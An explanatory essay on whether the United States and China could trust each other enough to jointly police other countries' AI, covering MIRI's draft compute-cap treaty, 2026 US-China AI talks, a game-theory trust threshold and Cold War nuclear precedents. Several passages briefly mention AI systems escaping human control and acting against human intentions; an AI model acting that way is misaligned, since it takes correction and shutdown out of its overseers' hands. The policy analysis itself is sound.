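# Could the United States and China trust each other enough to police other countries' AI together?

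## What would joint policing of AI involve, and how much trust would it need?

Joint policing of AI is an arrangement in which two powers agree to forbid certain AI projects and work together to detect and stop third parties that pursue them. The two powers are nearly always the United States and China, where most work on the most capable systems is done. The third parties could be any other state, any firm or any non-state group. No such arrangement exists. The idea appeals mainly to people who think that advanced AI could escape human control or give a small group terrible weapons. If they are right, a promise by the United States and China to hold back would only let others take the lead, unless the two countries also stopped them.

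Policing other countries' AI is different from complying with limits on one's own AI projects, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Neither government is likely to help close a data centre in a third country while it suspects its partner of running a bigger one at home.

### The steps

The two governments would first have to agree which projects to forbid. Their rule would have to be precise enough for an inspector to tell a banned project from a permitted one, so it could, for example, specify an amount of computation or a particular capability. They would then look for violations using satellite pictures, chip sales records, electricity use, informants and spies. When they found an offender, they would press it to stop, first through diplomacy and then through sanctions. If that failed, they would cut off its supplies, above all its compute (the specialised chips that developers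 use to train and run AI, and the calculations those chips perform). As a last resort, they would disrupt the project itself by cyberattack, sabotage or force.

The later steps require far more of the partnership than the early ones. Two rivals can write a rule together even if they deeply distrust each other. Detection requires each to take the other's intelligence seriously. Pressure strains each power's relations with its own friends. A cut-off works only if both keep to it, because one willing supplier can undo it. Disruption may mean that one power attacks a project in a country the other protects.

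### The fullest plan on paper

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit known for arguing that if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's, it would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty for a freeze, meaning an agreed halt to building AI beyond a set level. The freeze might last for decades.

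Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and are the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. Other states with significant power or special leverage over AI development may join the Council later, but it is meant to stay small so that it can change its rules quickly.

The treaty's central rule is a cap on training, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of how much computation went into making a model. The treaty would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and the coalition would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues cite figures of about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a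 Chinese model, and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would have broken the ban. People could keep using existing models.

A cap on computation can be enforced only because the computation needs hardware that someone can find. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If an H100 performs around $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. An unmonitored group that kept within the hardware rule could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

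That margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years, a result that once took $10^{24}$ FLOP would take about a ninth of that, and after several more, enforcers would have to worry about consumer computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. They think compliance could be checked through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work because the field is small, with perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and they say openly that they dislike it.

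Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, though the size of the American lead is disputed. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they expected the next contender to catch up, likely within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stayed out. The draft treaty becomes joint policing in the full sense when a state or group goes ahead regardless. Members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to whatever means they had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

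Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could absorb or suppress every other serious developer, but only if both powers were very worried about superintelligence. They concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, and they propose starting with more modest steps such as transparency measures. They also acknowledge that the plan would mean giving up the American technological lead, forgoing useful AI and risking leaking secrets to inspectors.

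According to the paper, each side will assume that the other is hiding chips, so the treaty gives special weight to independent verification by Washington and by Beijing. But the checks the paper describes most fully cover each country's own restraint and hardware. Action against holdouts depends on how hard each government presses friendly states in private, which is much harder to verify than the number of chips in a data center.

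In 2025 Thomas Friedman, a columnist at the *New York Times*, and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft, called on the United States and China to create a joint trust regime for AI, with common standards built into the AI systems themselves. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments mistrust each other and try to design around that, whereas Friedman and Mundie say the governments must build trust. A common standard suits companies that want customers in both markets, but a group that trains a model in secret has no reason to adopt it, so the regime would still need detection and enforcement.

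### What the two governments did in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up more at each meeting. Around the time of the first, in Beijing in May, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" with China to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors. The two sides dispute the scope of that phrase. Bessent's remark is probably the closest any official came that year to describing joint policing, because it concerns third parties.

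The mood around that summit was poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists some of the reasons, including a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. It also lists a dispute that matters more for policing. When the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply. Joint policing would have to avoid this pattern, in which one power tries to pressure a third country and the other tells its own firms not to go along.

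In September officials discussed AI during trade consultations, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, which differ in small ways. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and places the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses the ordinary term and places it "in November". Nobody explained the channel's purpose in detail, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would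 justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

Chinese commentators at 玉渊谭天 suggested a fuller agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"). The first subject was a common classification of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. The second was rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report. The third was a wider framework in which more countries would have a voice. Agreement on the classification would provide part of what a joint rule needs.

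The third fits poorly with a council of two. On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed talks with Washington but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a small group of visiting Americans, including Friedman, that the two countries should discuss rules for the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

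Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also warned against illusions about how far American and Chinese interests coincide. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

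The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump opposed global regulation of AI there, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control.

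In an interview back in Washington the next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no such pledge, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also defended new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department had moved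 to impose those limits three days before the summit.

Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue promised for November took place, and no report of a session had appeared by early December. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the talks should cover next, still gave November as the date of the next round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

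None of this is joint policing. The two governments have not published a list of projects they would both forbid, announced a joint search for such projects, or promised to act against anyone who runs one. Under the incident channel, as Bessent described it, each side would warn the other about serious trouble with its own models. The military pledge, which only one side has described in public, likewise covers only the two powers' own forces. The two sides have also agreed to talk, and such contacts might make policing easier later.

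### How much trust is enough?

Trust here means the probability one power assigns to its partner preferring real joint enforcement to exploiting the arrangement. A partner exploits it by letting the other side bear the burdens and restrictions while secretly evading them. This definition leaves out other senses of trust, such as affection, habit or confidence in someone's competence.

A simple game then gives a figure for how much trust cooperation requires. Each power either cooperates, by enforcing in earnest, or does not. Four outcomes matter to the power that is making up its mind:

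- *R* is the value of mutual cooperation, when both enforce.
- *T* is the value of cheating on a partner who cooperates.
- *P* is the value of mutual refusal, when neither enforces.
- *S* is the value of being the one who cooperates and gets cheated.

Let *p* be the probability that the partner is in good faith, and suppose for the moment that a partner in good faith always cooperates and a partner in bad faith never does. Cooperating is then worth $pR + (1-p)S$ on average. Holding back is worth $pT + (1-p)P$. Cooperation is the better choice when the first sum is larger, that is, when

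$$p(R - T) > (1-p)(P - S).$$

On the left is what a power gains by cooperating with an honest partner instead of cheating it, and on the right what it loses by cooperating with a dishonest one, each weighted by its probability. Solving for the point at which the two are equal gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of good faith at which cooperating beats refusing:

$$p^* = \frac{P - S}{(R - T) + (P - S)}.$$

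If *R* = 10, *T* = 7, *P* = 4 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 4/(3 + 4), or about 0.57. A government with these payoffs should join in if it thinks the probability of its partner's good faith is above that threshold. The payoffs are invented and nobody has measured the real ones, so 0.57 is not an estimate of the trust required. The formula is useful for showing which changes make cooperation easier and by how much.

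| What changes | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Joint enforcement is worth more | 14 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Cheating pays better | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Being cheated does less damage | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mutual refusal is more dangerous | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The result in the last row depends on the danger lowering the value of mutual refusal, *P*, while leaving the value of being cheated, *S*, unchanged. If the danger lowered both by the same amount, the gap between them would stay the same, and so would the threshold. If *T* rises to equal *R*, the threshold reaches 1 and no doubt about the partner is tolerable. If *T* exceeds *R*, cheating beats cooperating even against an honest partner, which is what bad faith means in this model.

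It is optimistic to assume that a partner in good faith always cooperates, because that partner must also decide whether to trust the other side. Suppose Washington puts the chance of Beijing's good faith at 0.7, and the chance that an honest Beijing would trust Washington enough to go ahead at 0.8. The probability that Beijing cooperates is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, just under the threshold. The arrangement can therefore fail to start even if both governments want it and each thinks the other probably does too.

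Joint policing also gives each power three things to fear from its partner. The partner might cheat directly, by running a forbidden project in a secret facility. It might cheat through a client (a state or firm that depends on it for protection, chips, money or technology), letting the client do the forbidden work and share the results. Or it might shirk, following the rules itself but putting little effort into enforcing them against third parties. An ordinary arms-control treaty between two powers raises mainly the first fear. With a threshold of 0.57, and if the three risks were independent, the partner would need about an 83 per cent chance of avoiding each one to have a 57 per cent chance of avoiding all three. They are probably not independent, since a government that plans to cheat at home has every reason to cheat abroad as well, so the chance required for each is somewhat lower.

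Shirking fits the definition of trust least well, because a government can shirk without planning to exploit its partner. It may do so because its customs service is corrupt, its companies are powerful or it is focused on other problems. To the other government, this would look much the same as bad faith.

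## Did nuclear rivals ever act together against a third country's program?

The United States and the Soviet Union never attacked another country's nuclear program together, but they discussed it. In 1963 and 1964 American officials asked Moscow to help stop China from building a bomb, and Moscow refused. In 1969 a Soviet official asked how Washington would react if his country destroyed China's nuclear sites, and the Americans discouraged the idea. What most resembled joint policing came in 1977, when a Soviet warning led both powers to pressure South Africa over a suspected test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa gave up the test but later built bombs.

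### Washington asks for help, 1963–64

John F. Kennedy first raised the problem of a nuclear China with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but made no progress. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified files to reconstruct what he did next. By January 1963 the alliance between Moscow and Beijing was visibly failing, and Kennedy hoped to exploit the split. His national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA on 10 January that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless the Chinese agreed to stop. On 22 January Kennedy told the National Security Council that he was negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow mainly to halt or delay the Chinese bomb.

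The next day W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to Kennedy to suggest a trade. The Soviets feared a West German bomb, and Harriman did not want one either. If Washington and Moscow reached an understanding on both Germany and China, he thought, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

In February the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how to get China to accept a test ban. Their report of 29 April listed options ranging from trade incentives and propaganda to sabotage, a naval blockade, air attacks and a tactical nuclear strike. In a covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic" because China might ignore a ban it had been forced to sign. If the United States acted alone, it would also risk retaliation and a wider war. LeMay expected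 blockades and conventional attacks to work better with Soviet help, or at least approval, and he thought Moscow's attitude might decide whether China fought back or gave in. But the chiefs doubted that Moscow would be interested. Burr and Richelson (2001) add, in their notes to the documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, that the chiefs underestimated the Sino-Soviet split and so overestimated Moscow's influence over Beijing.

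Over lunch on 17 May, Bundy anyway asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for a "private and serious exchange of views" about China. Dobrynin wanted to talk about the multilateral force, or MLF, a proposed fleet of missile-carrying ships under NATO control. The Americans had designed it to give West Germany and other allies without nuclear weapons a say in decisions about using them. Dobrynin said the plan made it no easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Bundy answered that the MLF would serve Soviet interests by tying West Germany more closely to NATO, but Dobrynin would not discuss China.

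In June Khrushchev agreed to receive an American envoy for the test ban talks, and Kennedy chose Harriman. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, wrote a paper for Harriman's trip, titled "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("Chicom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). Barber's plan began with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and ended with "jointly conducted U.S.-Soviet air strikes" on a minimum set of Chinese installations. He believed Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped the MLF or changed it substantially. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the MLF as part of a non-proliferation agreement, and Bundy saw it as something to bargain with. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were already too deeply involved.

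At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet cooperation the Chinese could be dealt with, "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, takes "accidental drop" to mean a bombing. The quotation comes from the diary of Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Government editors had cut it from the diary's official edition.

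Harriman's talks in Moscow opened on 15 July with a session of more than three hours in Khrushchev's office, according to his *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Kennedy had instructed him to stress that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all" and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program himself or accept American action. Their delegations had initialled the test ban by the time the two men met on 26 July, and Khrushchev was friendly. He called Kennedy's June speech on peace the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

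He offered nothing on China, saying he could not help isolate Beijing while France was also holding out against the test ban. He denied that a Chinese bomb would threaten the Soviet Union. He predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had one, since in his view those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

Kennedy then explored working with Taiwan instead. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief and the president's son, visited Washington and proposed commando raids on the Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to a place as remote as Baotou without being shot down. The two governments set up a group to study the idea, but no raid followed.

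After Kennedy's assassination in November, enthusiasm faded. In a study completed in April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack except in response to Chinese aggression. He warned that bombers might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, that China would probably rebuild within four or five years, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also thought that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia much, so preventing one did not justify the risk.

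On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear sites. But they wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning to China or even an agreement on "preventive military action", and the president approved the approach. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, again invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to talk privately about China's nuclear program. Dobrynin blamed Mao for the split with Moscow, but he assumed China would get the bomb and said it had "no importance" against either the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October.

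The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb, but the debris showed that this one used enriched uranium. Analysts had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also believed that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had produced the uranium for the test. A raid on Baotou alone, one option Robert Johnson had considered, would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

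### Why Moscow refused

Dobrynin's objection in 1963 was the MLF, and Barber and Harriman both assumed that Moscow would want something on Germany in return for help with China. But Washington never offered to drop the MLF in exchange for action against China, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done in return. In September 1964, when the MLF was still under discussion, Dobrynin argued mainly that a Chinese bomb hardly mattered.

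Khrushchev's point about France had some merit. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and would not sign the test ban, so punishing only China for defying it would have looked like a campaign against a communist country. Robert Johnson also thought the Soviets would not support action that singled out China unless France backed the underlying agreements. But Khrushchev still agreed to the ban without France. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that he agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories once Harriman accepted that it was important for the French to join later.

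Khrushchev probably did object to a Chinese bomb. The Soviet Union had begun withdrawing its nuclear assistance in 1959, before delivering a sample weapon it had promised. In September 1963, the State Department's intelligence chief concluded in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963) that Soviet leaders clearly opposed it. But their opposition does not mean they were willing to attack China to prevent it.

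Burr and Richelson put more weight on Khrushchev's position in the communist world. He still had some hope of mending relations with Beijing, and he would have faced a crisis of credibility among communist parties if word leaked that he had even discussed such a plan with Washington. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, possibly because Harriman was there. Khrushchev's position among communists is probably the best explanation for his refusal to discuss China at all, even in private. The MLF was another reason to refuse, and it was something Dobrynin could complain about.

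Trust mattered in one respect, because Khrushchev would have had to rely on the Americans to keep the talks secret, even though they benefited from the Sino-Soviet split and a leak would have widened it. But greater trust would probably not have changed his answer. If the United States had attacked alone, the Soviet Union would have been rid of the Chinese bomb, at least for a while, without sharing the blame. In the notation of the trust threshold, Moscow probably valued *T* (holding back while the partner acts) above *R* (acting together).

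*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, describes how American and Soviet negotiators settled their quarrel over Germany between 1964 and 1966. The agreement preserved NATO's existing nuclear arrangements, denied West Germany a nuclear capability of its own, and ended plans for the Multilateral Force (MLF). It opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

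McDonnell finds that such cooperation is more likely when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. The German settlement also spared both governments the hardest part of what Kennedy had wanted, which was for Moscow to help coerce one of its own allies. Instead, Washington had to restrain an ally of its own. The settlement came too late to affect China, which had tested early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

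### Moscow asks, 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and in August they clashed again on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west. On 18 August Boris Davydov, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov suggested that such a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao. Stearman said that Washington would be seriously concerned.

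Davydov was junior enough that Moscow could disown his question. It may have reflected a real plan, or the Soviets may have wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. Burr and Richelson do not decide between the two. Richard Nixon told his advisers that month that the United States could not let China be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union. On 5 September a senior State Department official, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that Washington would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major breach of the peace. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport six days later, border talks followed, and the Soviets never struck. Nixon's position is disputed. The journalist Patrick Tyler, whom Burr and Richelson cite, argued that Nixon seriously considered giving a Soviet attack tacit support.

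Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, had already made the case for refusing in an October 1963 paper that Burr reproduces. He argued that the United States should prolong the Sino-Soviet dispute by strengthening the weaker side. A modest Chinese nuclear force that could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States might therefore be useful. This was nearly the opposite of Kennedy's view, and Burr sees it as a basis for the diplomacy that Nixon and Henry Kissinger later conducted with both communist powers. By 1969 a Soviet strike would have destroyed a potential counterweight to the Soviet Union, Washington's main rival.

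The episode also helps explain the 1963 refusal. France had still not signed the test ban or the NPT, yet a Soviet official was now raising the possibility of an attack, so France's absence was probably not decisive in 1963. The comparison doesn't show which of the other two main causes mattered more, because by 1969 the MLF had been abandoned and Moscow no longer had a friendship with Beijing worth protecting.

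### The Kalahari test site, 1977

In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert in South Africa, which had not joined the NPT. On 6 August the Soviet embassy in Washington delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, asking President Jimmy Carter to help stop the test. The Soviets also alerted Britain, France and West Germany, and their news agency, TASS, soon made the accusation public.

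American intelligence photographed the site for itself and took the warning seriously. Washington and the other Western governments pressed South Africa for an explanation and a promise not to test. France had particular leverage because French companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station. The French foreign minister publicly warned of grave consequences for relations between the two countries. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to carry out a nuclear explosion, then or later.

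South Africa had promised to give up more than it intended to. In 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and later dismantled them. In August 1977 it had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and its engineers had been preparing a "cold" test, a trial of the device without a nuclear explosion. South Africa abandoned the test site under international pressure but continued to work on the weapons.

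| | China, 1963–64 | China, 1969 | South Africa, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet Union |
| Target's position | Estranged ally of Moscow | Enemy of Moscow, possible counterweight for Washington | Hostile to Moscow, dependent on Western trade and technology |
| What the other power was to do | Help coerce China, perhaps by joint air strikes | Accept a Soviet strike | Press South Africa to cancel a test |
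| Evidence | American pictures, partly misread | China had tested openly | Satellite pictures taken by both powers |
| Result | Refusal | Discouragement, no strike | Test cancelled, program continued |

South Africa was not Moscow's client, so the Soviets risked nothing by denouncing it, and they gained from embarrassing the Western governments that traded with it. Those governments had to put pressure on a country whose cooperation some of them valued. They were willing to do so partly because the request was modest. Carter needed diplomatic messages and French pressure, while Kennedy had wanted Khrushchev to consider an attack on China, the largest communist country in the world.

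It also helped that both sides could check the evidence themselves. Carter had reason to doubt Brezhnev, who had an obvious motive for accusing a friend of the West, but American intelligence could look at the same patch of desert. Moscow could then watch the site to see whether South Africa kept its promise not to test, though pictures of the Kalahari would not reveal bomb-making elsewhere. Partners in policing AI would face a similar gap, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

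### Non-proliferation as collusion

One common account of the NPT treats it as a grand bargain, in which most states give up nuclear weapons because they prefer a world where their neighbours do the same. Another treats it as a cartel, through which the existing nuclear powers stop other states from acquiring the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. Using a formal model of two superpowers, they conclude that widespread restraint requires the superpowers to collude in coercing some states, and that they can manage this only if most states comply voluntarily.

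The number of holdouts matters because each one adds to the work of enforcement. Suppose that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 10 to each superpower, and that stopping one determined state takes resources worth 4, or 2 from each if they share the work equally. With three holdouts, each superpower would spend 6, so enforcement is worth it. With six, each would spend 12, and both would do better to give up. If there are three holdouts but one superpower does nothing, the other must spend the full 12 and has no reason to continue. The numbers are invented, and Coe and Vaynman's model is more elaborate, but it creates the same pressure to share the work.

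The burden of enforcement is only part of the superpowers' reason for collusion. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of responses by historians and political scientists, point out that the superpowers also need to avoid exploitation. If Washington stopped its allies from building bombs while Moscow helped its own to get them, the United States would end up worse off for having cooperated. Another contributor, the historian Hal Brands, notes that states are more willing to give up the bomb when they expect the great powers to stop their neighbours from building one. Credible enforcement therefore reduces the number of holdouts, which makes enforcement less of a burden.

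Coe and Vaynman found support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies. In their account, the superpowers learned from experience to collude, because allies that acquired the bomb, most obviously France and China, became harder to manage.

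That fits the timing of the refusals in 1963 and 1964, before China had tested a bomb, but it fits the content of the talks less well. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of nuclear diplomacy, objected in the same forum that Germany had been Moscow's main concern all along, and that the superpowers reached agreement because each could now devastate the other. The record of the talks supports him on Germany. When Bundy asked about China, Dobrynin talked about the MLF, and the bargain that led to the NPT concerned West German access to nuclear weapons.

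The events of 1969 fit poorly with Coe and Vaynman's model, in which both superpowers want to stop the same states. They could fairly reply that China already had the bomb and that the NPT accepted it as a nuclear power, so a Soviet attack would not have enforced the treaty. Even so, the Americans had changed their minds about a Chinese bomb because of whom it threatened. A shared interest in preventing a weapon from spreading may not last if one partner comes to see the new owner as useful.

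South Africa in 1977 matches the model more closely. Only one suspected offender was outside the treaty, both superpowers objected, and applying pressure required little sacrifice. But the work was divided very unevenly, with Moscow giving the first warning and most of the leverage coming from the West. South Africa still went on to build bombs, so enforcement could fall far short even when neither superpower defected.

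Pakistan was a harder test of American enforcement. Brands quotes Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, as saying that the United States objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but "will now set that aside for the time being". Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz, whose work the forum also reviews, argue that the United States kept trying to limit the program, though Brands suspects that they overstate the case. Washington needed Pakistan for other purposes, and although it had not decided to help Pakistan build a bomb, the effect on enforcement was much the same as shirking.

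Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* offers another explanation, which relies less on coercion. It attributes the pace of proliferation largely to competition among the suppliers of nuclear materials and technology. Fewer countries can obtain what they need when suppliers act as a cartel, but competition between great powers makes it harder for suppliers to cooperate. On this view, Moscow's most effective measure against the Chinese program may have been its unilateral withdrawal of help. China still built the bomb, though the Americans thought the withdrawal had slowed the work.

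Macdonald questions how far a model built for two superpowers can be extended, and whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the non-proliferation regime.

For AI, the number of holdouts may be as much of a problem as the US-Chinese rivalry. Many governments could accept not having nuclear weapons once they believed their neighbours would do the same. Advanced AI could also bring economic growth, so more of them might refuse to give it up. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure to keep that number down. If too few states accepted the offer, policing the rest could require more than Washington and Beijing were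 willing to commit, however much they trusted each other.

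## Do Washington and Beijing fear the same AI projects?

Washington and Beijing fear the same AI projects only in part. Both worry about criminals and terrorists who could use AI to break into computer systems or make weapons, and neither has a reason to protect such people. Most other AI projects belong to a state or company that one of the two powers protects, supplies or does business with, and there the two governments' fears differ. The hardest case is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone can run or change it. American officials call some Chinese open-weight models dangerous, while Beijing presents open release as a public good.

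### How each government ranks the dangers

Neither government appears to have published a ranked list of the third parties it fears, so any ranking is an inference from what officials say and what they try to restrict.

Washington seems to worry most about Chinese AI companies. The protocol that Bessent described in May concerned non-state actors, but most of the American measures that followed targeted Chinese developers. In late July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale covert distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Bessent added that sanctions were "on the table", as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Washington's next concern is probably criminals and hostile states such as North Korea, and it worries little about the projects of American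 allies.

The foreign AI projects that worry Beijing most are probably American. Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public, alarmed Chinese officials and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry has also warned that AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself could threaten critical infrastructure, a danger that could come from anyone. Beijing worries more than Washington does about American allies that are rearming, above all Japan. The governments that Washington usually calls "rogue states", such as North Korea's and Iran's, are Chinese partners.

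Both governments also mention systems that escape human control. But any advanced laboratory could produce such a system, so the two governments cannot decide whom to police from this fear alone.

If this ranking is roughly right, each government worries most about the other's companies. The two would have to address that worry by limiting their own projects before they could turn to anyone else's.

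The clearest agreement is among experts, about the risk of criminals and terrorists using AI. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have brought specialists together to discuss AI in national security. One result, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), is a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander write that experts in both countries already share a "very general understanding" of AI's harmful uses and of reasonable countermeasures. They want the two governments to work together against the use of AI for cyberattacks and for help with making biological or chemical weapons.

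The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are unofficial, so participants can agree more easily, but their agreements commit nobody. The talks helped prepare an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

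### The dispute over open-weight models

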